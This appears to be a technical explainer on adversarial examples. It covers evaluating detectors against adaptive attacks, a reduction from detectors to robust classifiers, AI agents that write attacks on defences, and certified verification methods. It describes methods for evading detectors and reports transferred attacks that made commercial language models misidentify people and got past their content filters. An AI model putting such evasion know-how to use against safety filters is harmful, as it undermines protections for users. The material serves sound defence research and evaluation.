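- Raising epsilon does not make the attack succeed more often.
- The attack fails on some inputs even with no limit on distortion.

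The last check is useful because an attacker allowed unlimited changes can always replace the image with one from another class, so any failure must come from a flaw in the attack. Athalye and colleagues caution that these signs may not catch every case.

Hiding gradients also does not protect against adversarial examples made on a different model. In *Laundering AI Authority with Adversarial Examples*, Zhang, Peetathawatchai and colleagues (2026) ran ordinary PGD on publicly available image models and transferred the results to commercial systems, including GPT-5.4 and Claude Opus 4.6, without knowing their weights or architecture. Across six models, the attacks succeeded between 22% and 100% of the time in tests of causing models to misidentify people and of evading content filters.

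By 2020, most researchers who proposed defences also tested them with adaptive attacks, but this didn't make the results reliable. Tramèr and colleagues broke or substantially weakened all thirteen defences they examined, though nearly all had already been tested this way. They consider it a warning sign when an adaptive attack does little better than one that ignores the defence.

### Can an attacker raise the attack cost?

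Zhao and colleagues considered two ways around Attack as Defense. One adds attack cost directly to the attacker's loss $J$:

$$J'(x') = J(x') + \beta \cdot \max\big(C - c(x'),\, 0\big)$$

Here $c(x')$ is the attack cost, $\beta$ is a weight, and $C$ is the cost the attacker wants to reach, such as the average for natural inputs. Zhao and colleagues called this infeasible and did not test it. They argued that the step count has no gradient, and that a gradient-free search would have to rerun the detector's attack at every step of the search.

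The lack of a gradient is not a strong defence. In 2019, Yu and colleagues got around it by simulating one step of the defender's search and rewarding a change of label. Against Attack as Defense, an attacker can simulate the same step and reward the opposite result by minimising

$$\ell_t\big(x' + \alpha \cdot \mathrm{sign}(\nabla \ell_t(x'))\big),$$

where $\ell_t$ is the model's loss for the wrong class $t$ and $\alpha$ is the defender's step size. A low value means that the model still outputs $t$ confidently after the defender's first step. The sign function has no useful gradient, but the attacker can treat the defender's step as a fixed shift and recalculate it each time.

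This would probably work better when the threshold is low. The BIM detector's threshold was two steps on ImageNet, so simulating two or three steps would cover almost the whole test. The threshold was 35 steps on CIFAR-10 and 122 on MNIST, so a single simulated step would reveal much less.

In the 2019 results, removing the look-ahead terms made one of the attacks stronger, which is discouraging for this kind of loss. But that attack had to resist noise while staying close to the boundary, and those goals conflict. An attacker facing Attack as Defense doesn't have this conflict, because moving deeper into the wrong class serves both of its goals.

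An attacker can run the detector repeatedly, although this is slow. At 16 milliseconds per BIM step, checking whether a CIFAR-10 image survives 35 steps takes about 0.56 seconds, so an attacker could run 1,000 checks in just over nine minutes. Tramèr and colleagues evaded Yu and colleagues' detector with a search that used only the results of the detector's tests.

The attacker may not need to count steps, because finding a sufficiently robust misclassified input is enough. For BIM, the boundary distance is at most $\alpha$ times the attack cost, so any misclassified input with an L-infinity boundary distance greater than $\alpha\tau$ is certain to pass a detector with a threshold of $\tau$ steps.

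### Do robust adversarial examples need visible changes?

Zhao and colleagues agreed that this second approach was feasible, but replied that more robust adversarial examples need larger changes, which people might see or another defence might catch. They tested this by raising the confidence setting, $\kappa$, of the Carlini–Wagner attack.

On the standard MNIST and CIFAR-10 models, raising $\kappa$ increased the number of steps needed to attack the example again much faster than it increased the distortion. On MNIST, raising $\kappa$ from 0 to 8 increased the average number of steps from 1.01 to 42.59 and the average L2 distortion from 1.71 to 2.53. On CIFAR-10, the average distortion was still only 0.99 at $\kappa = 8$. Spread over all 3,072 values in the image, this is a typical change of about 4.6 on the 0–255 brightness scale, though some pixels may change more.

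They then combined the detector with other defences. On MNIST, they added an autoencoder, a network that compresses and reconstructs an image, and rejected images that it reconstructed poorly. On CIFAR-10, they used an adversarially trained classifier. They limited L2 distortion to 8.4 on MNIST and 1.6 on CIFAR-10. The table shows the share of attacks that succeeded.

| Defence | $\kappa = 0$ | $\kappa = 10$ | $\kappa = 20$ |
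|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST, Attack as Defense | 0% | 0% | about 3% |
| MNIST, autoencoder | about 21% | – | 0% |
| MNIST, both | 0% | 0% | 0% |
| CIFAR-10, adversarial training | 72% | 21% | 0% |
| CIFAR-10, adversarial training and Attack as Defense | 0% | at most 3% | 0% |

On CIFAR-10, the detector reduced the attack's success rate from 21% to at most 3% at $\kappa = 10$, a clear improvement over adversarial training alone. Zhao and colleagues highlight the fall from 72% to 0% at $\kappa = 0$ as evidence that the detector withstands adaptive attacks, but the result at $\kappa = 10$ is more relevant because at $\kappa = 0$ the attack doesn't try to evade the detector.

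The MNIST test may have stopped just as the attack was beginning to work. Between $\kappa = 0$ and $\kappa = 8$, the number of attack steps an example took rose by about 5.2 for each unit of $\kappa$. If that trend continued, examples at $\kappa = 20$ would take about 105 steps, close to the threshold of 122 that Zhao and colleagues used on another MNIST model. The distortion at $\kappa = 20$ was only about twice that at $\kappa = 0$, so the attacker had probably used less than half the distortion limit of 8.4. Higher values of $\kappa$ might have got many more examples past Attack as Defense.

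The autoencoder would probably have caught some of these, since it detected every example at $\kappa = 20$. But the attack that Zhao and colleagues describe has no term for evading the autoencoder, so the 0% for the combined defence doesn't show how it would perform against an attacker who targeted both parts. The autoencoder came from an earlier defence, MagNet, and Zhao and colleagues cite a 2017 paper in which Carlini and Wagner reported that MagNet was not robust.

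The claim that these attacks visibly distort the image has more support with adversarial training. Zhao and colleagues show an image of an aeroplane altered to pass both defences as a cat, and the outline of a cat is clearly visible in it. But the attack was not the strongest available, because it searches for the smallest change that gives the required confidence and can leave part of the distortion budget unused. A more direct attack would use the whole budget to find the misclassified image with the highest attack cost. An attacker could also try every value of $\kappa$ on each image, and the share of images for which at least one value works could exceed 3%.

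Varying $\kappa$ tests only one family of attacks, so an evading example may still exist when those attacks fail. Zhao and colleagues tested a single BIM detector with the z-score rule, which they considered weaker than their other versions. They reported no adaptive tests on ImageNet, where the low threshold might make the detector easier to evade. The independent test by Morimoto and colleagues used standard attacks, so it doesn't show how the detector performs against an attacker who knows about it.

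### Attacks written by AI agents

Tramèr and colleagues argued in 2020 that adaptive attacks "cannot be automated" and that people had to design them by hand for each defence. AutoAttack, the best automated tool at the time, only partially succeeded against two defences that Tramèr's team broke completely, and it could not be applied directly to detectors. The team also pointed out that, for any fixed attack, someone can build a weak defence that stops it.

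An AI agent, unlike a fixed tool, can read a defence's code and write an attack for it. *AutoAdvExBench* (Carlini, Rando and colleagues, 2025) tests how well agents do this on 51 implementations of published image defences and 24 simplified ones from a training course. An agent counts as breaking a defence if it reduces accuracy to less than half its normal level.

The agent's task had four stages: running the defence on an image, making it differentiable, carrying out a single-step attack and extending that attack to many steps. With Claude 3.7 Sonnet, the agent completed the first stage for 31 of the 51 published defences, the second for 22 and the third for 13. It broke 11, or 21%. Claude 3.5 Sonnet broke 75% of the simplified defences but only 13% of the published ones.

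Many failures had little to do with robustness. None of the models broke any of the 16 defences written for an old version of the TensorFlow library, because they kept calling functions that did not exist in that version. Other failures came from problems that human attackers also face. In one case, the agent made up a gradient for a step that had none, and this gradient was useless for finding adversarial examples. Carlini and colleagues note that human researchers now usually publish attacks only when they break many defences at once, such as the nine test-time defences that Croce and colleagues evaluated in 2022.

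Scores on *AutoAdvExBench* rose quickly. In the later conference version, Claude Opus 4 broke 30% of the published defences, and several agents together broke 37% of them and 87% of the simplified ones. Much stronger models have appeared since, so agents can probably break more now.

Agents can also invent attack methods. In *Claudini* (2026), agents repeatedly proposed, tested and improved attacks on language models, and the resulting attacks outperformed more than 30 existing methods. The paper recommends such automated search as the minimum standard for evaluating a defence. The 2020 argument against relying on one fixed attack still holds, but agents can now sometimes adapt an attack to a particular defence without a person.

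## Why a strong detector would imply a strong classifier

An attack can refute a detector's published results, but Tramèr found a way to judge them before anyone designs an attack. He works out what the results would imply about ordinary classifiers, whose robustness researchers have tested for longer and more strictly. One can turn any detector that is robust at distance $\varepsilon$ into a classifier that never rejects an input and is robust at distance $\varepsilon/2$.

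Suppose a detector on CIFAR-10 is reported to have 90% robust accuracy with detection at an L-infinity epsilon of 8/255. This implies a classifier with 90% robust accuracy at 4/255, but in 2022 the best classifier trained without external data reached about 79%.

### The construction

Let $g$ be the detector. The new classifier $h$ receives an input $\hat{x}$, which an attacker may have perturbed, and follows three steps:

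1. Run the detector on $\hat{x}$. If the detector gives a label, output that label.
2. If the detector rejects $\hat{x}$, search every point within $\varepsilon/2$ of $\hat{x}$ for a point $x'$ that the detector accepts, and output the detector's label for $x'$.
3. If no such point exists, output a random label.

Write $R$ for the error rate on natural inputs, $R_{\text{adv}}^{\varepsilon/2}$ for the share of natural inputs on which the classifier is not both correct and robust at $\varepsilon/2$, and $R_{\text{adv-det}}^{\varepsilon}$ for one minus the robust accuracy with detection. The theorem states that

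$$R(h) \le R(g) \quad\text{and}\quad R_{\text{adv}}^{\varepsilon/2}(h) \le R_{\text{adv-det}}^{\varepsilon}(g).$$

For example, suppose a detector on the line outputs A below −0.15, rejects everything from −0.15 to 0.2, and outputs B above 0.2. A natural input of class A is at −0.3, and epsilon is 0.4. The attacker can move the input up to 0.1 at most, where the detector still rejects it, so the detector is robust for this input.

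The classifier should then withstand any move of up to 0.2. If the attacker moves the input to −0.1, the detector rejects it, and the classifier searches from −0.3 to 0.1, where the only accepted points have the correct label, A. If the attacker instead moves the input by 0.35, to 0.05, the detector still safely rejects it, but the classifier gets it wrong because it searches from −0.15 to 0.25, where the only accepted points are labelled B.

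### Why the copied label is correct

Take a natural input $x$ with true class $y$ for which the detector is robust. The detector labels $x$ correctly, and it either rejects or correctly labels every point within $\varepsilon$. The attacker moves $x$ to some $\hat{x}$ at most $\varepsilon/2$ away. There are three cases:

- **The detector accepts $\hat{x}$.** Since $\hat{x}$ is within $\varepsilon$ of $x$, the label must be $y$.
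- **The detector rejects $\hat{x}$ and the search finds an accepted point $x'$.** By the triangle inequality, which states that a detour is never shorter than the direct route,

$$d(x, x') \le d(x, \hat{x}) + d(\hat{x}, x') \le \varepsilon/2 + \varepsilon/2 = \varepsilon.$$

The detector accepts $x'$, so it must also label $x'$ as $y$. If the detector rejects $\hat{x}$, the search always finds an accepted input, because $x$ itself lies within $\varepsilon/2$ of $\hat{x}$ and the detector accepts it.

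The classifier is therefore correct everywhere within $\varepsilon/2$ of every natural input on which the detector succeeds. The last case depends on the scoring rule, which counts a rejected natural input as an error.

Tramèr compares the construction to error-correcting codes, where natural inputs correspond to valid messages and perturbations to flipped bits. Suppose a sender repeats each bit three times, so the only valid messages are 000 and 111. The receiver can detect up to two flipped bits, because changing one or two bits of 000 never gives 111. But the receiver can correct only one, by choosing the nearest valid message. This recovers 000 from 010, but if two flips turn 000 into 110, the nearest valid message is 111. In general, a code that detects a given number of errors can correct half as many.

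### A slow classifier that needs no extra data

The search in step 2 makes the classifier impractical. At a radius of 4/255, each of the 3,072 values in a CIFAR-10 image can take up to nine brightness levels, which gives about $10^{2931}$ images to check. For a neural network, no known method searches such a space reliably in a reasonable time.

A heuristic search would keep part of the guarantee. If the detector is robust for the natural input, any accepted point the search finds has the correct label, so the classifier can fail only when the search finds none. A wrong label would mean that the accepted point was an undetected adversarial example within epsilon of the natural input, or that the detector had failed on the natural input itself.

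The classifier in the theorem needs no extra training data, because it uses the trained detector unchanged and adds computation only when classifying an input. The lack of extra data matters more than the existence of a robust classifier, which most researchers already assume because people easily recognise slightly altered images.

Some known limits on robust classifiers therefore apply to detectors too. Tsipras and colleagues showed in 2019 that, for certain tasks, any classifier with high natural accuracy must have low robust accuracy at some distance $\varepsilon$. By the theorem, a detector with the same natural accuracy must have robust accuracy at least as low at $2\varepsilon$. Tramèr's paper gives the detector's distance as $\varepsilon/2$, which appears to be a mistake.

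Computational limits on learning robust classifiers don't carry over to detectors. *Adversarial Examples from Cryptographic Pseudo-Random Generators* (Bubeck, Lee and colleagues, 2018) constructs a task for which a very robust classifier exists, but learning one is computationally hard under a standard cryptographic assumption. An efficient detector for that task would imply only a slow classifier, which would not contradict this result. Detection could therefore still be much easier than classification in practice. A strong classifier also implies a strong detector, with some loss of natural accuracy, so the two tasks are equally hard apart from computing time and the factor of two in distance.

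### Would unlimited computation make classifiers robust?

A surprisingly good detector is suspicious only if the slow classifier it implies would also be surprising. This requires assuming that even unlimited computation at inference would not make classifiers much more robust than the best ones known. Without that assumption, an impressive detector might simply show that a long search can make a classifier much more robust.

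Tramèr considers the premise likely but not proved, and gives two reasons to think that data is the main limit. Schmidt and colleagues proved in 2018 that robust classification on a synthetic task with Gaussian data needs more training data, however much computation is available. Adversarial training also already reaches 100% robust accuracy on the CIFAR-10 training images, so its errors on new images are a failure to generalise, which a longer search during training would not obviously fix.

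Attempts to gain robustness from extra computation at inference have also been disappointing. In *Evaluating the Adversarial Robustness of Adaptive Test-time Defenses*, Croce, Gowal and colleagues (2022) tested image classifiers that run an optimisation on each input. None was significantly more robust than ordinary classifiers, and some weakened the underlying model. But these methods used a tiny fraction of the computation that Tramèr's construction allows, so their failure doesn't show what an exhaustive search could do.

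More computation during training has made classifiers more robust. In *Adversarial Robustness Limits via Scaling-Law and Human-Alignment Studies*, Bartoldson, Diffenderfer and colleagues (2024) trained a CIFAR-10 classifier on 300 million synthetic images, using more than $10^{21}$ arithmetic operations. It reached 74% robust accuracy at 8/255, three percentage points above the previous best. RobustBench, a public leaderboard of robust classifiers, lists the model as using no extra data. The best 2021 model in that category reached 66.1%, so computation can partly replace new photographs.

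These gains require a lot of computation, however, and Bartoldson and colleagues estimated that matching human performance would take about $10^{30}$ operations even with unlimited CIFAR-10 data. Their results also concern training, whereas Tramèr's classifier does its extra computation at inference. Tramèr argues that a classifier trained with unlimited computation should be at least as strong as one that only searches around a finished detector.

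A mathematical result gives reason for caution about the premise. *Does More Compute Make Every Adversarial Attack Transferable?* (Gluch, Goldwasser and Struss, 2025) constructs a task on which computation after the input arrives provably helps. Under cryptographic assumptions, a defence that uses such computation on this task withstands attackers who can defeat every fixed model trained within the same budget.

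That task is very different from image classification because it is generative, so one input can have many valid answers, and because the attacker can submit any input rather than a small change to a natural one. Gluch and colleagues say Tramèr's theorem does not apply to their setting. They also discuss experiments by Zaremba and colleagues in which giving reasoning models more computing time made them more robust to many attacks. McDonald and colleagues found that the extra time helps mainly when training has already made the model robust to similar inputs.

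For small perturbations of images, the premise is plausible but rests on limited evidence. A detector could be a modest advance if it implies a classifier five points better than the best known one. If the implied classifier is 45 points better, there has been either a breakthrough or an error in the evaluation, and an error is more likely given the history of broken detectors.

### From published error rates to an implied classifier

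Few detection papers report robust accuracy with detection. When a paper gave the false positive rate (FPR) and false negative rate (FNR) at one threshold, Tramèr used the bound

$$R_{\text{adv-det}}^{\varepsilon}(g) \le \text{FPR} + \text{FNR} + R(g).$$

Here $R(g)$ is the model's ordinary error on natural images. A defence can fail on an image because the classifier mislabels it, because the detector rejects the unaltered image, or because an adversarial version gets through. Adding the three rates counts some images more than once, so a paper may have implicitly claimed an even higher accuracy than the bound. A single AUROC isn't enough for this calculation, so Tramèr left out papers that reported only that.

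*When Not to Classify* (Miller, Wang and Kesidis, 2017; journal version 2019) gives one example, a detector tested on CIFAR-10. The detector models the typical hidden-layer activations for each class. An altered image should look unusual for the class the network chose and too typical of another class, probably the original one. The detector measures this as a disagreement between its own model's class probabilities and the network's.

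Their network classified 89.47% of natural test images correctly, so its ordinary error was about 10.5%. Tramèr calculated a robust accuracy with detection of at least 75% at an L2 epsilon of 2.9, which leaves about 14.5 percentage points for false positives and false negatives combined. The implied classifier would have 75% robust accuracy at an epsilon of 1.45, compared with 30% for the best real classifier.

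The likely explanation is that the main experiments did not measure worst-case robustness. Miller and colleagues mostly tested attackers who knew the classifier but not the detector, though they ran one experiment with a fully informed attacker. Their strongest attack, Carlini and Wagner's method, targeted one randomly chosen wrong class, whereas a worst-case attacker could pick any wrong class.

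### The fourteen detectors

Tramèr applied the test to 14 detectors. The five by Feinman, Ma, Roth, Xu and Yu, each with colleagues, are already familiar. Another is Miller's, and teams led by Grosse, Raghuram, Lee and Jha built four more. The last four are by Yin, Kolouri and Rohde; Ma and Liu; Li, Bradshaw and Sharma; and Hendrycks and Gimpel. The table compares the result claimed for each detector with the best classifier result Tramèr had at half the distance. Two detectors appear twice because their designers tested them on two datasets.

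| Dataset | Detector | Norm and $\varepsilon$ | Claimed accuracy with detection at $\varepsilon$ | Best classifier at $\varepsilon/2$ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST | Grosse | L-infinity, 0.5 | 98% | 94% |
| MNIST | Ma and colleagues | L2, 4.2 | 99% | 72% |
| MNIST | Raghuram | L2, 8.9 | 74% | 0% |
| CIFAR-10 | Yin, Kolouri and Rohde | L2, 1.7 | 90% | 66% |
| CIFAR-10 | Feinman and colleagues | L2, 2.7 | 43% | 36% |
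| CIFAR-10 | Miller and colleagues | L2, 2.9 | 75% | 30% |
| CIFAR-10 | Raghuram | L2, 4.0 | 56% | 10% |
| CIFAR-10 | Ma and Liu | L-infinity, 4/255 | 96% | 85% |
| CIFAR-10 | Roth and colleagues | L-infinity, 8/255 | 66% | 79% |
| CIFAR-10 | Lee | L-infinity, 20/255 | 81% | 59% |
| CIFAR-10 | Li, Bradshaw and Sharma | L-infinity, 26/255 | 80% | 44% |
| ImageNet | Xu and colleagues | L2, 1.0 | 67% | 54% |
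| ImageNet | Ma and Liu | L-infinity, 2/255 | 68% | 55% |
| ImageNet | Jha | L-infinity, 2/255 | 30% | 55% |
| ImageNet | Hendrycks and Gimpel | L-infinity, 10/255 | 76% | 30% |
| ImageNet | Yu and colleagues | L-infinity, 26/255 | 7% | 5% |

Twelve of the 14 detectors implied a classifier better than any known, though none of the papers claimed such an advance. Tramèr describes the implied classifiers as far beyond the state of the art, but the gaps range from 2 points for Yu and colleagues' detector to 74 for Raghuram's on MNIST.

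Most of the papers tested only attacks that ignored the detector, and Tramèr treated those results as estimates of worst-case performance. A designer could object that the paper never claimed the detector would withstand adaptive attacks. That would resolve the contradiction, but the designer could no longer claim that the detector is secure against such attacks.

Raghuram and colleagues used adaptive attacks, but their MNIST result at an L2 distance of 8.9 cannot hold against a worst-case attacker. That distance is greater than the average distance between a digit and the nearest digit of another class, so an attacker can often replace a digit with a genuine example of another class.

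Much smaller changes can also alter what an image shows. Bartoldson and colleagues made adversarial CIFAR-10 images at 8/255 by attacking their most robust network, and estimated from a small human study that about 10% of them no longer fitted their original label.

The test can give reason to doubt a detector, but passing it doesn't show that the detector works. Roth and colleagues' noise-based detector implied a classifier with 66% robust accuracy, below the 79% already achieved. The classifier implied by Yu and colleagues' detector exceeded the best existing one by only two points, partly because they had reported the detector's weak results against an adaptive attack. Yet better attacks evaded both detectors completely.

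### Do newer classifiers change the verdicts?

Classifiers have improved since 2022, which could make some of the claims less remarkable. RobustBench usually reports results at only one radius for each dataset and norm, so few of its results exactly match the distances in the survey. However, a model's robust accuracy cannot rise as the radius grows, so its result at a smaller radius is an upper limit on its robust accuracy at a larger one, and its natural accuracy is an upper limit at every radius.

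On CIFAR-10, the best listed classifier has 73.71% robust accuracy at an L-infinity distance of 8/255. Robust accuracy cannot rise with distance, so no listed model can match the 81% at 10/255 implied by Lee's detector, or the 80% at 13/255 implied by Li, Bradshaw and Sharma's. Ma and Liu's detector implies 96% at 2/255, which is higher than the best natural accuracy of any listed model, 95.23%.

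*RobustBench*, by Croce, Andriushchenko and colleagues, also covers L2 perturbations and ImageNet. Its best CIFAR-10 classifier has 84.97% robust accuracy at an L2 distance of 0.5, so no classifier it lists can reach the 90% at 0.85 implied by Yin, Kolouri and Rohde's detector. Its best ImageNet classifier has 59.68% at 4/255, below the 76% at 5/255 implied by Hendrycks and Gimpel's detector. With these two, there are five detectors whose implied classifiers are still better than any on the leaderboard.

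Miller and colleagues' detector almost certainly belongs with them, although no result is listed at an L2 distance of 1.45. Progress at a distance of 0.5 has been modest, from 80.42% for a 2021 model by Rebuffi and colleagues to 84.97% for the current leader. Reaching 75% at 1.45 would require a 45-point improvement over the result Tramèr used. The same reasoning applies to Raghuram's CIFAR-10 detector, where the gap is 46 points.

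Other verdicts are now weaker. Ma and Liu's ImageNet detector implies a classifier with 68% robust accuracy at 1/255. The leading ImageNet model has 78.62% natural accuracy and 59.68% robust accuracy at 4/255, and a straight line between these figures gives about 74% at 1/255. A current classifier therefore probably matches the implied 68%, although Ma and Liu's CIFAR-10 result remains implausible. Newer models have probably also closed the two-point gap to the classifier implied by Yu and colleagues' detector, and perhaps the seven-point gap for Feinman and colleagues. The tables have no results for MNIST or for L2 attacks on ImageNet, so they provide no basis for updating the other three verdicts.

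RobustBench normally excludes defences that run an optimisation at inference, so it wouldn't accept Tramèr's slow classifier. Its results show the robustness of classifiers that run quickly, so they cannot be used to test the premise that unlimited computation at inference would add little robustness.

### Patches and other changes without a metric

The theorem holds for any metric, including L2 and L-infinity distance. Its proof relies on the triangle inequality, so it doesn't cover adversarial patches as researchers usually measure them. A patch, such as a sticker on a stop sign, can change the pixels in one small region by any amount, and its size is the number of adjacent pixels it covers.

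Suppose an attacker puts a small patch in one corner of an image. The classifier, searching for an image the detector accepts, might then change a small patch in the opposite corner. The resulting image differs from the original in two separate places. A detector designed for one patch may not handle this image correctly, so the classifier may copy a wrong label.

A weaker version of the argument still works. If a detector is robust to any two patches of a given size, the same search gives a classifier that is robust to one such patch. The attacker changes one region and the search changes another, so every image the search considers has at most two altered regions. A detector tested only against single patches doesn't imply a robust classifier in this way, so comparing it with robust classifiers can't show whether its results are plausible.

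## How local robustness is certified

A certificate proves that a given model's label stays the same within a given radius of a given input, under a given norm. Attacks can show that a defence fails, and comparisons with known classifiers can show that its results are implausible, but neither can prove that the label is stable. The proof has to cover every point within the radius at once because there are far too many to test one by one.

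### The smallest margin in a neighbourhood

Let $c$ be the label the model gives to $x$. At a nearby point $x'$, the margin is the score for $c$ minus the highest score for any other class. Verification looks for the smallest margin within the radius $r$:

$$M(x, r) = \min_{\|x'-x\|_p \le r}\; \min_{i \ne c}\,\big(f_c(x') - f_i(x')\big)$$

If $M$ is positive, the model is locally robust at $x$. If $M$ is negative, some point within the radius gets a different label. Melis, Martínez Del Rincón and Sharma (2026), in *Improving Certified Robustness via Adversarial Distillation*, use the same formula with the true class in place of $c$, because they measure certified accuracy, the share of test inputs that the model classifies correctly and a verifier proves robust.

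A verifier is a program that tries to determine the sign of $M$. *Faster Verified Explanations for Neural Networks* (De Palma, Dolcetti and Urban, 2026) describes three possible outcomes: the verifier proves robustness, finds a counterexample, or fails to decide. Failing to decide usually means that it ran out of time or that its estimates were too rough.

A verifier is sound if it never certifies an input at which the model is not robust. It is complete if, given enough time, it always finds either a proof or a counterexample. *The 7th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2026)* (Ladner, Kaulen et al., 2026) describes two tools that lack one of these properties. SuperSimple, which is sound but incomplete, runs a PGD attack, then tries a quick proof, and answers "unknown" if both fail. SobolBox samples many points and may report that a property holds because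 it found no violation, so its positive answers are unsound.

A small network can show how the main methods work. It has two inputs and two ReLU units, which leave positive numbers unchanged and turn negative ones into zero:

$$z_1 = \max(0,\, x_1 - x_2), \qquad z_2 = \max(0,\, x_1 + x_2)$$

The score for class A is $z_2$ and the score for class B is $z_1 + 0.5$, so the margin for A is

$$m = z_2 - z_1 - 0.5.$$

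At the input $(0.6, 0.5)$, the units output 0.1 and 1.1. The margin is 0.5 and the label is A. We want to know whether the label can change if each coordinate moves by at most 0.2.

### Exact solving

Without the ReLU units, the network would be linear and the smallest margin would be easy to find. Each unit follows one of two linear rules, outputting either its input or zero. Exact methods cover every combination of these choices.

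Reluplex, which Katz and colleagues published in 2017, uses satisfiability modulo theories (SMT), a technique for deciding whether a set of logical and arithmetic conditions can all hold at once. It checks whether the neighbourhood contains any point where the model scores another class at least as high as the current one. If no such point exists, the model is robust there.

Reluplex first treats the input and output of each ReLU as separate variables and finds values that satisfy the linear equations. It then repairs, one at a time, the units whose values break the ReLU rule. If a unit keeps needing repairs, Reluplex splits the problem into two cases, one with the unit on and one with it off. Splitting only at this point matters because 100 units have about $10^{30}$ on–off combinations, many of which never need to be checked separately.

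MIPVerify, the tool behind the exact error rates of Tjeng and colleagues, turns the choices into a mixed-integer program, an optimisation problem in which some variables must be whole numbers. Suppose a unit's input $a$ always lies between $l$ and $u$, with $l < 0 < u$. The program adds a variable $\delta$ that can only be 0 or 1, and four conditions on the output $z$:

$$z \ge 0, \qquad z \ge a, \qquad z \le u\,\delta, \qquad z \le a - l(1 - \delta)$$

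With $\delta = 0$, the first and third conditions force $z$ to be zero. With $\delta = 1$, the second and fourth force $z$ to equal $a$. A standard solver can then minimise the margin. In the example, the smallest margin is 0.1 with the first unit on and 0.3 with it off, so the model is robust at a radius of 0.2. The solver can also minimise the distance to an input that the model labels differently, which gives a boundary distance of 0.25.

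These methods are complete, but in the worst case their running time grows exponentially with the number of undecided units. Reluplex's original test case was ACAS Xu, a set of 45 small networks for aircraft collision avoidance. Ladner and colleagues report that the original checks took from seconds to days, and that some never finished. The 2026 competition allowed 116 seconds for each check.

### Interval and linear bounds

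It is often enough to prove that the smallest margin is above zero without finding its exact value. Interval bound propagation (IBP) calculates a range for every unit, layer by layer. If the inputs to a layer have midpoints $\mu$ and can each vary by $\rho$ in either direction, a linear step with weights $W$ and offset $b$ gives

$$\mu' = W\mu + b, \qquad \rho' = |W|\,\rho,$$

where $|W|$ contains the absolute values of the weights. A ReLU then replaces any negative end of a range with zero.

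In the example, $x_1$ ranges from 0.4 to 0.8 and $x_2$ from 0.3 to 0.7. The difference $x_1 - x_2$ therefore ranges from −0.3 to 0.5, and the sum $x_1 + x_2$ from 0.7 to 1.5. After the ReLU step, $z_1$ is between 0 and 0.5 and $z_2$ is between 0.7 and 1.5. The lowest margin these ranges allow is

$$0.7 - 0.5 - 0.5 = -0.3.$$

The result is negative, so the interval bounds are inconclusive. They combine the smallest $z_2$, which needs $x_1 = 0.4$, with the largest $z_1$, which needs $x_1 = 0.8$, and no single input can have both values of $x_1$.

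*Uncovering the Limits of Proof Sharing for Neural Networks* (Das, Ugare and colleagues, 2026) calls a unit stable if its range before the ReLU does not cross zero. The second unit is stable and outputs $x_1 + x_2$. The first is unstable because it can be on or off within the neighbourhood. Unstable units are the main source of error in these calculations, and the errors accumulate from layer to layer.

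CROWN, a method from 2018, keeps track of how each unit depends on the inputs. It encloses the output of an unstable unit between two straight lines:

$$\alpha a \;\le\; \max(0, a) \;\le\; \frac{u\,(a - l)}{u - l}, \qquad 0 \le \alpha \le 1$$

It then works backwards from the margin, replacing each unit with whichever line gives a valid lower bound. Here the margin falls as $z_1$ rises, so CROWN uses the upper line, $0.625(x_1 - x_2) + 0.1875$. Substituting it gives

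$$m \;\ge\; 0.375\,x_1 + 1.625\,x_2 - 0.6875.$$

The right-hand side is smallest at $x_1 = 0.4$ and $x_2 = 0.3$, where it equals −0.05. This is much closer to the true minimum of 0.1, but still not enough for a proof.

### Splitting a unit

We can resolve the case by treating the first unit separately when it is on and when it is off.

- **On.** Here $z_1 = x_1 - x_2$, so the margin is $2x_2 - 0.5$. Since $x_2$ is at least 0.3, the margin is at least 0.1.
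- **Off.** Here $z_1 = 0$, so the margin is $x_1 + x_2 - 0.5$, which is at least 0.2.

Both bounds are positive and the two cases cover every possibility, so the label is A throughout the neighbourhood. The table compares the methods on this example.

| Method | Lower bound on the margin at radius 0.2 | Robustness proved for radii below |
|---|---|---|
| Interval bounds | −0.3 | 0.125 |
| Linear bounds | −0.05 | 0.183 |
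| Linear bounds after one split | 0.1 | 0.25 |

No method could prove robustness at a radius of 0.3, because the point $(0.6, 0.2)$ has a margin of −0.1 and gets the label B.

Branch and bound repeats this process on larger networks:

1. Calculate a lower bound on the margin. If it is positive, this case is finished.
2. Otherwise, search for a counterexample. If the search finds one, stop.
3. If neither step settles the case, choose an unstable unit and split the case in two.
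4. Continue until no cases remain, which proves robustness, or until time runs out.

The leading tool of this kind is α,β-CROWN, which adds two improvements to CROWN. The α part adjusts the slope of each lower line by gradient ascent to get the best bound, instead of fixing it in advance. The β part makes use of the condition that each split adds. In the "off" case above, we ignored the fact that $x_1$ cannot exceed $x_2$. Because $x_1 - x_2$ is never positive there, adding any positive multiple of it to the margin still gives a valid lower bound:

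$$m \;\ge\; x_1 + x_2 - 0.5 + \beta\,(x_1 - x_2), \qquad \beta \ge 0$$

With $\beta = 1$, this becomes $2x_1 - 0.5$, which raises the bound for this case from 0.2 to 0.3, the exact minimum. Verification takes fewer splits when the bounds are better.

The number of cases can still grow quickly. Ren, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Mining Verdict Boundaries for Neural Network Verification*, ran α,β-CROWN on two MNIST networks with a limit of 1,000 seconds per problem. For the network with 512 ReLU units, it proved 89 of 100 problems and found counterexamples for 4. For the network with 1,024 units, it proved 51, found counterexamples for 2 and left nearly half undecided. The search trees had 163 cases for the smaller network and 2,535 for the larger one. The tests ran on an eight-core processor, although α,β-CROWN normally runs faster on a graphics card.

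Some recent work saves time by reusing results between related problems. Finding the largest radius a verifier can certify requires many checks around the same input. Elsaleh, Davis and colleagues (2026), in *Incremental Neural Network Verification via Learned Conflicts*, store combinations of on and off units that earlier checks ruled out, which made such tasks up to 1.9 times as fast. Tzour-Shaday and Drachsler-Cohen (2025), in *Mini-Batch Robustness Verification of Deep Neural Networks*, verify similar images together, which reduced the average total time for sets of MNIST and CIFAR-10 images from 13 hours to 5.

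### Networks with a built-in speed limit

Another approach limits how fast the model's scores can change. If moving the input by a distance $d$ can change the margin by at most $Kd$, the model is robust at every radius below

$$m(x) / K.$$

The number $K$ is a Lipschitz constant. Multiplying the constants of the individual layers gives a valid $K$ for the whole network, but it is often much too large. In the example, with L-infinity distance, each of the two layers has a constant of 2, so the product is 4 and the certified radius is only $0.5/4 = 0.125$, half the true boundary distance.

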